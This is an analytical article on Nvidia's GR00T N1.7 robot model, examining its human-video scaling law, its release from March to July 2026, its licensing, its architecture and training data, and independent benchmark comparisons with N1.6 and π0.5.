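L is the error, D is the amount of video and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula is a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic scale for D, which is why Nvidia calls the law log-linear. The fit has an R² of 0.9983, so the line accounts for almost all of the variation among the five errors.

Nvidia defines D as a number of hours, but this can't be right. At 20,000 hours, ln(D) is 9.9 and the formula gives about −0.006, while a squared error can never be negative. If D stands for thousands of hours, the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, so this is probably what the researchers meant. The unit makes no difference to the value of a doubling:

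0.003·ln(2D) − 0.003·ln(D) = 0.003·ln(2) ≈ 0.0021

Going from 1,000 to 2,000 hours of video therefore cuts the error by about 9 percent, and going from 10,000 to 20,000 cuts it by about 12 percent, but the second step takes ten times as many additional hours. Nvidia reports no evidence of diminishing returns. That is fair for each doubling, although each additional hour reduces the error by less than the one before.

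Nvidia sensibly did not extrapolate its line. The line would reach zero error at about 3 million hours, but nobody can predict a person's movements perfectly from an image and an instruction. Five points are also too few to establish the shape of the curve. A power law through the same two endpoints would differ from Nvidia's line by at most about 0.0005 within the tested range, but at a million hours it would give an error of 0.008 instead of 0.003.

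The more useful claim is that the prediction error tracks the robot's performance, since developers could then judge a dataset without weeks of robot trials. The evidence for this is thinner, consisting of five models in which both measures improved as the data grew, and almost any two measures that improve with data will be correlated. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), a study from Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutes, found that squared error on held-out data often failed to match real-world performance. Averaging 16 predictions is a further problem because the average of several good paths can be a bad one, as with the two ways around the cup.

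*Motus2* (2026), a later project, reports the same pattern with other data. Prediction error fell log-linearly as egocentric video, filmed with stereo cameras, increased from 2,000 to 20,000 hours. On five dexterous tasks with 20 attempts each, success rose from 0 to 51 percent with pretraining on human data, and to 84 percent after mid-training. The trend is therefore probably not specific to Nvidia's footage, at least up to 20,000 hours.

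### Was it the first scaling law for dexterity?

In April, Nvidia described the result as "the first-ever scaling law for robot dexterity". Scaling laws for robots in general were already well over a year old. In the Tsinghua study, people recorded demonstrations with hand-held grippers, and the researchers then ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. The gap between a robot's score and a perfect score shrank as a power law in the number of different objects and places in training. About 50 demonstrations with the same object in the same place were enough, and adding more soon stopped helping.

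That finding affects how to interpret EgoScale's scaling law, because a larger sample of Nvidia's video contains more objects, workplaces and people as well as more hours. The law therefore doesn't show what more hours of the same activities would achieve. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), which measured success on robot tasks directly, identifies diversity as a dimension of scaling separate from duration.

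In *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, Sartor and Thompson (2024) fitted power laws to the scaling experiments they found in 327 papers. The average exponent across 131 experiments on data size was −0.276. At the median exponent, −0.217, halving the error rate takes about 24 times as much data. EgoScale's robot results look ordinary by comparison. With 20 times the data, the shortfall from perfect completion fell from 0.70 to 0.29, an exponent of about −0.29. The comparison is rough because Sartor and Thompson used success rates without partial credit.

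In November 2025, three months before EgoScale, Generalist AI made the closest rival claim to Nvidia's. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports a power law between the amount of pretraining data and the prediction error after post-training, based on 270,000 hours of data. The 16 task sets included tests of dexterity, such as building with Lego, and the company confirmed the trend on real robots in blind comparisons. Pei's (2026) survey of the field, *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, notes that Generalist AI collected its data with wearable pincers shaped like its robots' grippers.

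Whether Nvidia was first therefore depends on the meaning of dexterity. Generalist AI was earlier if fine work with a pincer counts, but EgoScale appears to have been the first if the term requires a hand with many independently moving fingers. Even then, the formula describes how well a model predicts human movement, and Nvidia gives no formula for the robot's own performance. Generalist AI also overreached when it said, a year after the Tsinghua study, that GEN-0 showed "for the first time that scaling laws exist in robotics".

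### From EgoScale to N1.7

The EgoScale policy and N1.7 are different models. N1.7 has a different backbone and was pretrained on robot and simulation data as well as the human video. Nvidia's April post describes the human pretraining but doesn't mention mid-training, on which the one-shot results depended. It lists the Unitree G1, the YAM arms and the AgiBot Genie 1 as the robots used to validate N1.7, but not the R1 Pro used in the EgoScale tests. The score of 0.71 is therefore weak evidence of how well the downloaded model will work for a developer.

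Li and colleagues tested the released N1.7 on hands like those in EgoScale, comparing it with their own model, SHAPE, and with π0.5, a later version of Physical Intelligence's π0. Most of the team works at Sharpa Robotics, which makes the hands. All the models were trained on the same 196 to 447 demonstrations per task, for tasks such as inserting a battery and reconnecting a USB plug. Each model made 120 attempts. N1.7 completed 42.5 percent of them, π0.5 50.8 percent, and SHAPE 63.3 percent. With partial credit, their scores were 0.51, 0.63 and 0.80. Chance could explain the gap in full completions between N1.7 and π0.5, but not the one between N1.7 and SHAPE.

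N1.7 was trained on about seven times as much human video as SHAPE, so the amount of video can't explain the ranking. Human video did help SHAPE, though. When Li and colleagues trained a second version without it, keeping the design, robot data and training budget the same, the score fell from 0.80 to 0.64. On a simulated GR-1 with simpler 6-DoF hands, the same change lowered success from 72.2 to 65.2 percent, compared with 62.6 percent for N1.7. These results support EgoScale's main idea but suggest that N1.7 benefits less from its video than another design might.

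In EgoScale, training on video updates the backbone only through the action head. SHAPE also trains the backbone itself to predict a compressed version of each movement, as a sequence of tokens. For models fine-tuned on human demonstrations alone, adding this task during pretraining raised success on the robot from 7 to 21 out of 60 attempts. In most of the remaining failures, the hand reached the object but closed too loosely to lift it.

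### Simple grippers

EgoScale did not test a two-fingered gripper, which many robot arms have. On these arms, most of the finger detail that Nvidia worked to preserve reduces to opening and closing. The evidence that human video still helps them comes from other projects.

Ma and colleagues converted human hand movements into gripper commands and pretrained a world action model, which predicts both how the scene will change and which movements to make. As they increased the video from 100 to 5,000 hours, the error on robot data fell log-linearly, with an R² of 0.94 for unfamiliar tasks. Pretraining on human video also led to a 24 percent lower error than pretraining on 5,000 hours of recordings from various robots, and a 90 percent higher success rate on unfamiliar real-robot tests.

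The value of human video relative to robot data varies between studies, and *Zeva-Ego* (2026) found a lower one. Starting from π0.5, training on up to 10,000 hours of human video raised success on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark, from 63.8 to 75.3 percent. About 2,000 hours of robot demonstrations did nearly as well, at 74.7 percent, so an hour of robot data was worth four to five hours of video. The two studies used different models, and Ma and colleagues had carefully selected their video for variety, whereas Zeva-Ego's was noisy. π0.5 had also already been trained on robot data.

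The robot's shape probably matters too. *EgoStudy* (2026) points out that differences in how people and robots move can limit transfer even when the hand tracking is accurate. Pei cites a company experiment in which a human-like robot scored 28.3 points higher than a conventional arm after both trained on the same sensor-glove recordings, though each task had only a few trials. Owners of gripper arms can reasonably expect some benefit from N1.7's human pretraining, but probably less than EgoScale measured on a human-like hand.

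## From announcement to general release, March to July 2026

Nvidia announced N1.7 on 16 March 2026 at GTC, its developer conference in San Jose. It released the weights about a month later and a version it called generally available in July.

### The March announcement

In one of two press releases that day, Nvidia (2026) called N1.7 "now commercially viable for real-world deployment". This could mean that the model works well enough to be worth paying for, or only that its licence permits business use. The second reading is safer, because Nvidia gave no test results for N1.7 in the release and stressed the licence in its April posts. In the other release, about its robotics partners, Nvidia (2026) said N1.7 was "now available in early access with commercial licensing".

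At the same event, Nvidia introduced Alpamayo 1.5, a 10-billion-parameter VLA for self-driving vehicles that plans the next 6.4 seconds of a car's path and generates a written explanation of the manoeuvre. According to an Nvidia fact sheet (2026), its backbone is Cosmos-Reason2-8B, a larger relative of the one in N1.7, and developers run Alpamayo 1.5 in data centres to train and check smaller models for the car.

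Cosmos 3 is a world model that can generate video of how a scene might develop, answer questions about images and predict actions. Nvidia announced it in one of the March releases and described it as "expected to come soon" in the other. The company launched it in Taipei on 1 June with two versions, Super and Nano, ready to download, and planned to release a third, Edge, for real-time use (Nvidia, 2026).

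Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also previewed GR00T N2, promised for the end of the year. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that the company introduced GR00T 2 in November.

### When the weights appeared

Nvidia's March press release said N1.7 was "now available", but a copy of the code repository's front page archived on 7 April still presented N1.6 as the newest release. On 17 April, Nvidia wrote that it was releasing N1.7 in early access, and linked to the weights on Hugging Face and the code on GitHub. That post appears to be the earliest dated public offer of the files. Selected partners may have had the model in March, which would explain the wording of the press release.

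Nvidia's announcements from March and April 2026 don't support the release date of 18 March 2026 that some accounts give. The error most likely comes from the launch of N1 on 18 March 2025. The model card gives no release date, because Nvidia listed only the two download sites in that field.

Delays of this kind were common for Nvidia's models in 2026.

| Model | Announced | Weights public | Days between |
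|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16 March | 19 March | 3 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 16 March | 17 April, in early access | 32 |
| Cosmos 3 Super and Nano | 16 March | 1 June | 77 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 31 May | 4 August | 65 |

The gap may have been longer than three days. Nvidia warned in *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) that most of the links would take a few days to work. A reader who tried them got "page not found" errors, and a co-author of the post suggested checking again early the following week. The date of 19 March comes from a catalogue entry, Nvidia's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* (2026).

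### Early access: permission without support

In the April post, Nvidia wrote that commercial licensing "enables production deployments today", and named material handling, packaging and inspection as uses. Nvidia was more cautious in the README for the same release, where it offered early access for experiments, prototypes and research, and listed production deployment with commercial support as coming at general availability.

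The two statements are compatible because permission to use the model doesn't include a promise of help from Nvidia. N1.7 dropped the research-only restriction that had applied to N1.6. Nvidia wrote on its forum that the release "removes the licensing barrier for moving to deployment". Other barriers remained, and Nvidia had not yet committed to helping users with them.

In May 2026, the licence allowed companies to use N1.7 commercially, for example on a packaging line. If a code update made a robot malfunction, a company could report the problem on GitHub, where Nvidia offered "best-effort" support, meaning that it would try to help but guaranteed nothing. The company could fix its own copy of the code, but Nvidia was not accepting outside contributions to the official version while the code was still changing. Nvidia had also postponed the complete benchmarks, so companies could not easily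 tell whether their robots were performing as they should.

The README documents some known faults. The software relied on a version of Triton, a compiler for graphics processors, that didn't recognise CUDA 13, the newest generation of Nvidia's programming platform. Nvidia's robot computer, Jetson Thor, runs CUDA 13, so its owners had to apply a patch first. On the GB300, a data-centre processor, one common method of speeding up the model failed, and Nvidia told users to choose another. Such problems are ordinary in new software, but a factory would want them fixed before it depended on the model.

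The early-access release also had limited support for humanoid robots. Nvidia supplied four fine-tuned versions of N1.7, all for robots with a single arm. For the Unitree G1, a humanoid, it provided instructions for recording demonstrations, fine-tuning the model and running it with a whole-body controller, but no ready-to-run version. Nvidia published its apple-moving model for the G1 on 1 July.

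### The July development platform

Nvidia's next step was to package the model with the tools around it. In its July post on the Isaac GR00T Development Platform, Nvidia argued that robotics teams lose time joining programs that were never designed to work together and that store data in incompatible formats. The platform covers the whole process:

- Isaac Lab-Arena builds a simulated scene, and later tests the trained model in it.
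- Isaac Teleop records demonstrations from a person wearing a headset or other tracking device.
- N1.7 and its training scripts turn the demonstrations into a model for the task.
- Isaac ROS and Jetson Thor run that model on the robot.

Developers can use the whole chain or replace parts of it with their own tools. Nvidia had started to write the model's name as "GR00T 1.7", without the N.

In the same month, Nvidia and Hugging Face added N1.7 to LeRobot, Hugging Face's open library for training robots and sharing their data. They had announced the partnership in March. The early-access code could already read a variant of the second version of LeRobot's data format, but developers with recordings in the third version had to convert them back. After the July integration, developers could fine-tune and run N1.7 within LeRobot.

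The Robot Report covered the news on 8 July in *NVIDIA and Hugging Face bring new models and frameworks to LeRobot* (2026), so the integration happened by then.

### General availability

It is unclear whether early access ended when the platform launched. In the July post, Nvidia described both the platform and the model as available "today for any developer to use". But on its product page, as archived on 8 July, Nvidia still described N1.7 as an early-access model "ahead of the full commercial release". In CodeForGeek's *NVIDIA Isaac GR00T N1.7 and Newton 1.4 Explained*, Aditya Gupta reports that the official repository listed N1.7 as generally available when he checked it on 28 July. The change therefore probably came between 8 and 28 July, though it could have come slightly earlier if Nvidia was late in updating its product page.

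In the early-access README, Nvidia told users of desktop graphics cards to install Python 3.10, but by 28 July it required Python 3.12. Anyone following the new instructions had to rebuild their software environment, which was a small job for a researcher but a nuisance for a company with a tested system.

Nvidia also described the model in more detail. The early-access README mentions 20,000 hours of human video and an unspecified amount of robot data. In July, Nvidia gave totals for real and simulated data and named the simulated sources, which included the RoboCasa kitchen tasks used to test N1. It also reported gains over N1.6 on two sets of benchmarks, though only as percentages.

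Other features that Nvidia promoted in July were already available in early access. Developers could export the full model to ONNX, a format that many programs can read, and to TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running networks faster on its own chips. The base model has the same name, GR00T-N1.7-3B, in the early-access README and in the July post. The general release therefore seems to have changed the software and documentation more than the network, although Nvidia could have replaced the files without renaming them. A developer who had fine-tuned N1.7 in April probably didn't need to repeat that work.

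Nvidia had promised commercial support for production at this stage. Its July post explains the tools and training steps but does not specify what that support would include or cost.

General availability means the software is stable, but stable software can still control a robot badly. Gupta points out that a simulator only approximates friction, contact and the delays in a robot's motors. A model that succeeds in simulation still needs supervised trials on the real robot, with conservative limits on movement and a safe fallback for situations unlike those in its training.

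### Why Nvidia gives the model away

Nvidia says it releases its models openly because sharing speeds up the field. In the March announcement, Kari Briski, an Nvidia vice president, called open-source AI "a global force for innovation". In the LeRobot announcement, Nvidia said that the cost of data, models and computing still holds robotics back. More recently, it has also presented its open models as a way to advance American leadership in technology.

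Nvidia also has a commercial reason to release the model openly. In March, Huang described Nvidia's "full-stack platform" of computing, open models and software as the foundation of the robotics industry. The free model is part of that platform, and Nvidia sells the hardware it runs on. On its product page, the company recommends its DGX Cloud service for training, RTX PRO 6000 cards for simulation and the Jetson AGX Thor computer for the robot. It lists only its own hardware as supported for N1.7.

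Giving away the weights probably costs Nvidia few sales. Most robotics companies could not afford pretraining on the scale of EgoScale, so few of them would have bought the hardware for it. With the weights, they can start fine-tuning on a single large graphics card. If their product succeeds, every robot they sell will need an onboard computer. Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA Reveals Open Humanoid Robot Platform for Academic Research* quotes Huang on a "multitrillion-dollar economic opportunity" in humanoid robots.

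Nvidia benefits from having many users. It counted 2 million robotics developers on its tools in March and 3 million in July. Users report faults and request features, and Nvidia says it based some of the changes in Alpamayo 1.5 on their feedback. People who learn to build robots with one company's tools also have a reason to keep using them.

Independent reporters have noticed the same strategy. Rojas (2026), in *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design*, describes the tools that Nvidia added in October as an attempt to draw more makers of industrial robots into a single software stack. eWeek's *Nvidia Cosmos 3 Brings Open Weights to Robotics* cautions that open weights don't guarantee a production system that can run on any company's cloud or chips. This warning about Cosmos 3 also applies to N1.7. A developer could export N1.7 to ONNX and try to run it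 on another company's processor, but would have to do without TensorRT and Nvidia's installation scripts, and test the result alone.

For N1.7, this dependence comes mainly from convenience. Nvidia has been more explicit with the driving data it publishes alongside Alpamayo. The data's licence covers only the development of vehicles "using NVIDIA technology" and expires 12 months after download.

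## What changed in N1.7, and how much better it performs

N1.7 differs from N1.6 mainly in its backbone and training data. Nvidia's lists of new features make the change look larger because they include several that N1.6 already had.

| Part | N1.6 | N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | A 2-billion-parameter model of the Eagle type | Cosmos-Reason2-2B |
| Camera images | Original proportions | Original proportions |
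| Action head | 32 layers | 32 layers |
| Movements | Relative for most robots | Relative, in a format that robots and people share |
| Pretraining data | More than 10,000 hours of robot data | About 32,000 hours of robot data and human video, and 8,000 hours from simulation |
| Faster run-time formats | TensorRT available | ONNX and TensorRT for the whole pipeline |

Nvidia's README for N1.7 lists relative actions and the use of images in their original proportions among the improvements. Nvidia had already described both, along with the 32-layer action head, on its N1.6 page four months earlier.

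The action heads of N1.7 and N1.6 have the same number of layers but differ in size. In *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, Chand and Villa Floran (2026) counted 1.62 billion parameters outside N1.7's backbone and 1.42 billion outside N1.6's.

Developers could already speed up N1.6 with TensorRT. With N1.7, they can convert every stage to TensorRT, from image processing to motor commands, except on the Jetson Orin robot computer, where it still handles only the action head.

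N1.7 has a second way of controlling a Unitree G1. The model predicts a compact code, and a learned whole-body controller called SONIC keeps the robot balanced and turns the code into movements of the legs, arms and hands together. One fine-tuned model can then make the robot walk and handle objects on a single instruction.

### Eagle or Cosmos

Nvidia has described N1.6's backbone in different ways. It calls the backbone an internal variant of Cosmos-2B on the N1.6 page and a variant of Cosmos-Reason-2B in the N1.6 README. In the N1.7 README and on the card for the apple-moving model, Nvidia writes that Cosmos-Reason2-2B replaced "the Eagle backbone used in N1.6".

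"Eagle" and "Cosmos" probably refer to the same network. N1.6 loads a backbone called Eagle-Block2A-2B-v2, so its architecture comes from Eagle, the family that N1 and N1.5 also used. "Cosmos" most likely refers to how Nvidia trained it, with tasks about physical action. If so, N1.7 changed the architecture and kept the emphasis on physical reasoning.

The new backbone, Cosmos-Reason2-2B, uses the architecture of Qwen3-VL, a family of open VLMs from the Chinese company Alibaba. On its own, it can locate objects in two or three dimensions, explain its answers and suggest what a robot should do next, according to Nvidia's software catalogue.

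Nvidia's model card for N1.7 lists a separate text encoder, T5. This is probably an error, because Qwen3-VL processes text in its own language layers.

For N1.5, Nvidia trained the old and new designs on the same data, which showed that the design mattered. Its posts on N1.7 include no such comparison. The backbone and the data changed together, so a better score for N1.7 doesn't show which change helped.

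### Why relative hand movements let video teach a robot

N1.6 already predicted most movements relative to the robot's current pose. N1.7 extends this to people by representing human wrist movements the same way as movements of a robot's end effector (its hand or gripper).

Suppose a worker facing north reaches 10 centimetres forward for a cup. Measured in metres east and north of a corner of the room, the worker's hand moves from (2.00, 1.00) to (2.00, 1.10). A robot faces east, with its gripper at (0.40, 0.30), measured from the robot's base, and a cup 10 centimetres in front of the gripper.

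Copying the worker's final position would send the gripper to (2.00, 1.10), more than two metres from the base and beyond the reach of most arms. Subtracting the worker's two positions gives (0, 0.10), a movement of 10 centimetres north. This is better, but the robot faces east, so its gripper would move sideways and miss the cup.

The solution is to measure the movement from the hand's own point of view. If *p* and *p′* are the hand's positions before and after, and *R* is the rotation that describes where the hand points, the relative movement is:

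d = Rᵀ(p′ − p)

For the worker, *d* is (0.10, 0), meaning 10 centimetres forward and nothing to the side. The robot applies the same *d* from its own position and in its own direction:

p′(robot) = p(robot) + R(robot)·d = (0.40, 0.30) + (0.10, 0) = (0.50, 0.30)

The gripper reaches the cup. EgoScale's formula for wrist movement does the same in three dimensions and includes the wrist's rotation. Software on the robot can then calculate the joint angles that produce the movement. The worker's joint angles would be little use, because a robot with a longer forearm has to bend its elbow differently to move its hand by the same amount.

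This format doesn't remove differences between hands, which the model still has to learn from robot data. A person can slide two fingers through the handle of a cup, while a gripper may have to grasp the rim from above.

N1.7 still uses joint commands. The code's label for one robot arm includes both relative end-effector movements and relative joint movements, and the apple-moving tutorial uses a layout of 43 joints. Nvidia calls the shared format a key factor in how well N1.7 works across robots, but the README includes no experiment that tests the format separately.

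### How much data, and of what kind

In April, Nvidia wrote that N1.7 had learned from 20,854 hours of human video. In July, it reported about 32,000 hours of real data and 8,000 hours from simulation. The July figure for real data is higher because it includes robot demonstrations as well as human video. Subtracting the video leaves about 11,000 hours of robot demonstrations.

That remainder is consistent with the more than 10,000 hours of robot data mentioned in the N1.6 README, so N1.7 probably kept most of the earlier collection and added the human video to it. The match is only approximate because the N1.6 figure may include some simulation.

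Human video therefore makes up about 52 percent of the 40,000 hours, real robots about 28 percent and simulation 20 percent. These shares don't show how much each source influenced the model, because developers usually train on some datasets more often than their size would suggest.

The April post exaggerates the change in training data. Nvidia contrasts the human video with "the few thousand hours of robot teleoperation data used to train N1.6". But N1.6 added those few thousand hours to the data from N1.5, and N1.6's total was several times larger.

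N1 was also trained on human video, but N1.7 used roughly eight times as much and represented human actions in the same way as robot actions, instead of as latent actions.

The simulated data come from RoboCasa, BEHAVIOR (a set of household tasks) and a simulated version of the GR-1 humanoid. RoboCasa is also a common benchmark, so a good score on it is weaker evidence that N1.7 can handle new situations than it would be for a model that had never trained on RoboCasa data.

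Nvidia's model card lists 21.6 million "data points". If these make up the 40,000 hours, each lasts 6.7 seconds on average, so a data point is probably a short clip.

### The cost of pretraining

Nvidia estimates in the model card that training took 120 hours on 64 computers, each with four GB200 processors. That makes 256 processors and 30,720 processor-hours. The electricity estimate comes from a formula:

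256 × 1.2 kW × 0.8 × 120 hours × 1.4 ≈ 41,288 kWh

The 1.2 kilowatts is the power of one processor. Nvidia doesn't label the other two factors, but 0.8 is presumably the average load and 1.4 an allowance for cooling and other equipment. At 410.5 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, emissions come to 16.9 tonnes.

The result is a calculation from rated power, so actual electricity use might have been different. It also appears to cover a single run, leaving out the electricity Nvidia would have used on experiments, failed attempts and training the backbone, which it had produced separately. Even so, five days is short for a model of this kind. Generating the artificial video for N1 took about 105,000 processor-hours, though on slower L40 cards.

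### What Nvidia's own results show

Nvidia made stronger claims about N1.7's performance in July than in April. In the early-access README, it described N1.7 as having "comparable performance to N1.6", with better generalization and language following. In July it reported gains over N1.6 of 10 percent on DROID-F0, 61 percent on DROID-F6, 5 percent on SimplerEnv Bridge and 2 percent on SimplerEnv Fractal.

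DROID is a dataset of about 76,000 demonstrations, or 350 hours, that people recorded with robot arms in 564 scenes across 52 buildings. The variety makes it useful for testing a robot in unfamiliar places. But because DROID consists of recordings, anyone who uses it as a test has to choose the tasks and the scoring. In the July post, Nvidia doesn't explain what F0 and F6 stand for, what it measured or how many attempts it made. It also doesn't say there whether it compared the base model or a fine-tuned version, and its code supports DROID tests of both.

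SimplerEnv simulates two real laboratory set-ups, so researchers can test models trained on real recordings without using the robots. The first, Bridge, has a small WidowX arm and is named after a dataset of 60,096 demonstrations in 24 environments. In its four standard tasks, the arm puts a spoon on a towel, a carrot on a plate, one block on another and an aubergine in a basket.

Nvidia's version of Bridge adds opening and closing a drawer, according to LoongForge's *GR00T-N1.6 SimplerEnv Guide*, a manual for running the tests with other software. Nvidia's average may therefore differ from one that uses only the four standard tasks. A set-up error can also easily ruin a score. The guide says that if the simulator does not provide the gripper's position, the arm barely moves in the drawer tasks and never takes hold.

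Fractal uses a larger robot from Google. *STAR* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes six tasks for it, including picking up a drink can, moving one object near another, and opening a drawer and putting something inside.

The July post doesn't give the scores behind the four gains or specify whether they are percentage points or relative increases. For example, if N1.6 had succeeded in 30 percent of attempts, a gain of 61 percentage points would bring N1.7 to 91 percent, while a relative gain of 61 percent would bring it to about 48 percent.

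A low starting score is plausible. On RoboLab, Nvidia's own leaderboard for general-purpose robot models, N1.6 completed 87 of 1,200 attempts, or 7.2 percent, and none of the 170 attempts at complex tasks. π0.5 completed 28.0 percent. N1.7 isn't on the leaderboard, but a relative gain of 61 percent would raise N1.6's score to only 11.6 percent.

The gains also have to exceed the 5 to 6 percent by which Nvidia's results can vary between training runs. The table shows what it would take for each advertised gain to exceed 6 points.

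| Benchmark | Advertised gain | If the gain is in points | If the gain is relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID-F0 | 10% | Exceeds 6 points | Exceeds 6 points only if N1.6 scored above 60% |
| DROID-F6 | 61% | Exceeds 6 points | Exceeds 6 points if N1.6 scored above about 10% |
| SimplerEnv Bridge | 5% | Falls short | Falls short at any score |
| SimplerEnv Fractal | 2% | Falls short | Falls short at any score |

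Only the DROID-F6 gain is likely to be a real improvement under either interpretation. The two SimplerEnv gains could come from a lucky run, unless Nvidia averaged several runs, which it doesn't mention. The README's cautious word is therefore appropriate for the SimplerEnv results.

Nvidia also adjusts fine-tuning for each benchmark. Its software randomly hides the joint readings so that the model relies more on the camera. It hides them 80 percent of the time for Bridge, 50 percent for Fractal and 20 percent for the long tasks in LIBERO, another benchmark. Such tuning is normal, but developers who use the default setting on a new task may get worse results than Nvidia did.

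None of the four results involves a humanoid, although Nvidia promotes N1.7 as a model for humanoids. DROID, Bridge and Fractal all use single-armed robots. The model card lists humanoid tests, including 24 tasks on a simulated GR-1, but gives no scores for them.

### LIBERO: N1.7 with few demonstrations

The most detailed outside comparison comes from Chand and Villa Floran, at Stanford and California Polytechnic State University. They fine-tuned N1.5, N1.6, N1.7, π0 and π0.5 on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with a single arm, and included N1 in some of the tests. Nvidia's N1.6 page also lists a Rahul Chand as an author. If this is the same person, the study isn't fully independent, although its results don't reflect well on Nvidia.

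The researchers used four groups of ten tasks. Spatial varies the layout of the objects, Object varies the objects themselves, Goal varies what the robot has to do, and Long contains tasks that require several steps in a row. For each group, they trained the models on the full set of about 400 demonstrations and on much smaller samples. They tested every saved copy of a model in 400 attempts and reported the best result, which slightly inflates all the scores.

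| Tasks and demonstrations | N1.5 | N1.6 | N1.7 | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, 25 | 44.8 | 4.5 | 27.5 | 35.8 | 75.0 |
| Spatial, 50 | 73.0 | 30.8 | 60.5 | 63.0 | 94.2 |
| Object, 50 | 69.5 | 40.2 | 59.2 | 44.5 | 86.2 |
| Goal, 50 | 51.2 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 42.8 | 73.8 |
| Long, 100 | 50.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 49.8 | 86.8 |
| Spatial, all 432 | 98.8 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 97.7 | 97.2 |
| Goal, all 428 | 94.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 92.8 | 98.0 |
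| Long, all 379 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 89.8 | 85.0 | 98.0 |

All figures are success rates in percent. The number of demonstrations is for the whole group, so 50 means about five per task.

N1.6 and N1.7 are nearly equal when trained on all the demonstrations, but with only 50, N1.7 leads by 30 points on Spatial and 19 on Object. These gaps are far larger than the variation Nvidia reports between runs, and they are the best outside evidence that N1.7 improved on N1.6. They also suggest that Nvidia's two descriptions could both be true, because the versions perform alike when training data are plentiful and N1.7 does better when they are scarce. The advantage isn't general, though, since the models tie on Goal with 50 demonstrations and N1.6 is slightly ahead on Long with 100.

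The older N1.5 did better than both with few demonstrations on Spatial, Object and Goal. Chand and Villa Floran conclude that a newer model with better general abilities isn't necessarily easier to adapt. Another possible explanation is that they trained on each sample for six or seven passes, so a smaller sample also meant less training. Judging by the run lengths they report, seven passes through 50 Spatial demonstrations take fewer than 900 steps, but Nvidia recommends a few thousand. With all the Spatial data, N1.7 needed 3,000 steps to reach 70 percent success, while N1.5 needed 1,400.

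The small-sample scores may therefore partly measure how fast each model learns. N1.7 has about 50 percent more parameters outside its backbone than N1.5. With longer training, it might have caught up, or it might have started to memorise the few demonstrations it had.

π0.5 beat every GR00T model at every sample size. With 25 demonstrations of the long tasks it scored 63.5 percent, more than N1.7 scored with 100. The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes a model, was five times higher for the π models, and Chand and Villa Floran treat this comparison as only indicative. But the gap on Long persists with all the data, where they trained each model until its score had roughly levelled off. A lack of training time is unlikely to explain that.

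N1.7's one clear advantage appeared when the researchers froze the backbone and trained only the rest of the model on all the data. N1.7 scored 96.8 percent on Spatial and 91.0 percent on Long, about the same as before. π0.5 fell from 97.2 to 74.0 percent on Spatial and from 98.0 to 47.2 percent on Long. Chand and Villa Floran attribute this to pretraining, in which the action heads of the early GR00T models learned to work with a backbone that hardly changed, while both parts of the π models learned together. N1.7 is the better choice for a developer with the resources to train only the action head.

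### Bridge, RoboCasa and cloth

N1.7 outperformed π0.5 in a test on SimplerEnv Bridge. For *Act with Intent*, Lee, Mo and Han (2026) fine-tuned both models at POSTECH, a South Korean university, and ran each through the four standard tasks three times. Their reported percentages are consistent with 50 attempts per task in each run, or 600 per model.

| Task | N1.7 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spoon on towel | 84.7 | 78.0 |
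| Carrot on plate | 79.3 | 72.7 |
| Block on block | 57.3 | 32.0 |
| Aubergine in basket | 36.0 | 26.7 |
| Average | 64.3 | 52.3 |

The 12-point lead is too large to be explained by chance variation between attempts alone. But the three test runs used the same trained model, so they don't capture the variation between training runs. The method in *Act with Intent* also keeps the backbone frozen. If Lee and colleagues froze it in the π0.5 baseline too, they removed the part of training that π0.5 depended on most in the LIBERO tests. That could explain why the ranking reversed.

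*Act with Intent* also lists N1.5 at 29.2 percent, but that figure comes from an earlier publication and may reflect different training. The difference between 29.2 and 64.3 percent is therefore not a reliable measure of progress from one version to the other.

On the 24 kitchen tasks of RoboCasa, Lee and colleagues measured 64.1 percent for N1.7, which had already seen RoboCasa data during pretraining.

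Tests on physical robots are rarer. Li and colleagues compared the models on hands with 22 degrees of freedom, and N1.7 finished behind π0.5, though the gap in completed attempts could be due to chance. Across all tests by outside researchers, N1.7 finished behind π0.5 more often than ahead of it, but the order depended on the robot and on which parts of the model the researchers trained.

Developers have also tried N1.7 on soft objects, which are hard for robots to handle because cloth can take so many shapes. Deformable Bench is a set of simulated tasks in which two arms handle cloth and bags. Its model card *GR00T N1.7 — flatten_tshirt* describes a version of N1.7 fine-tuned to spread out a crumpled T-shirt on a table with two Piper arms. The simulation uses one program to calculate how the cloth folds and stretches and another to produce realistic camera images. This shows that developers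 can train N1.7 for such work, but not how often the robot succeeds.

### Does N1.7 reason about subtasks?

Nvidia calls N1.7 a "reasoning" model and claims that breaking tasks into subtasks makes it more reliable in long jobs. In April, Nvidia said that "task decomposition and multi-step reasoning happen" in the backbone. It had already made a similar claim for N1.6, advertising "more reliable task decomposition".

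The complete Cosmos-Reason2-2B can write a plan. Asked how to clear a table, it might list picking up the cup, carrying it to the sink and coming back for the plate. N1.7 doesn't produce a written plan, because its action head uses features from a middle layer of that model. Those features may well contain information about the current subtask, but developers have to look for evidence of this in the robot's behaviour, since they have no plan to check or correct.

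Suitable experiments would include training N1.7 with and without labels for each subtask, and comparing it with N1.6 on tasks of increasing length. Neither the April post nor the July post includes results from such experiments.

The long tasks in LIBERO resemble the second experiment, and N1.7 shows no clear advantage on them. With 50 demonstrations it scored 30.0 percent, against 28.0 for N1.6. With 100 the scores were 52.0 and 56.0, and with all the demonstrations they were 89.8 and 88.4. Each score comes from 400 attempts, so each of these differences could be due to chance. N1.7 also needed 9,600 training steps to reach 70 percent, compared with 7,200 for N1.6. These are simulated tasks for one arm, so N1.7 could still be better at long jobs on a humanoid, but Nvidia has not yet published results for those.

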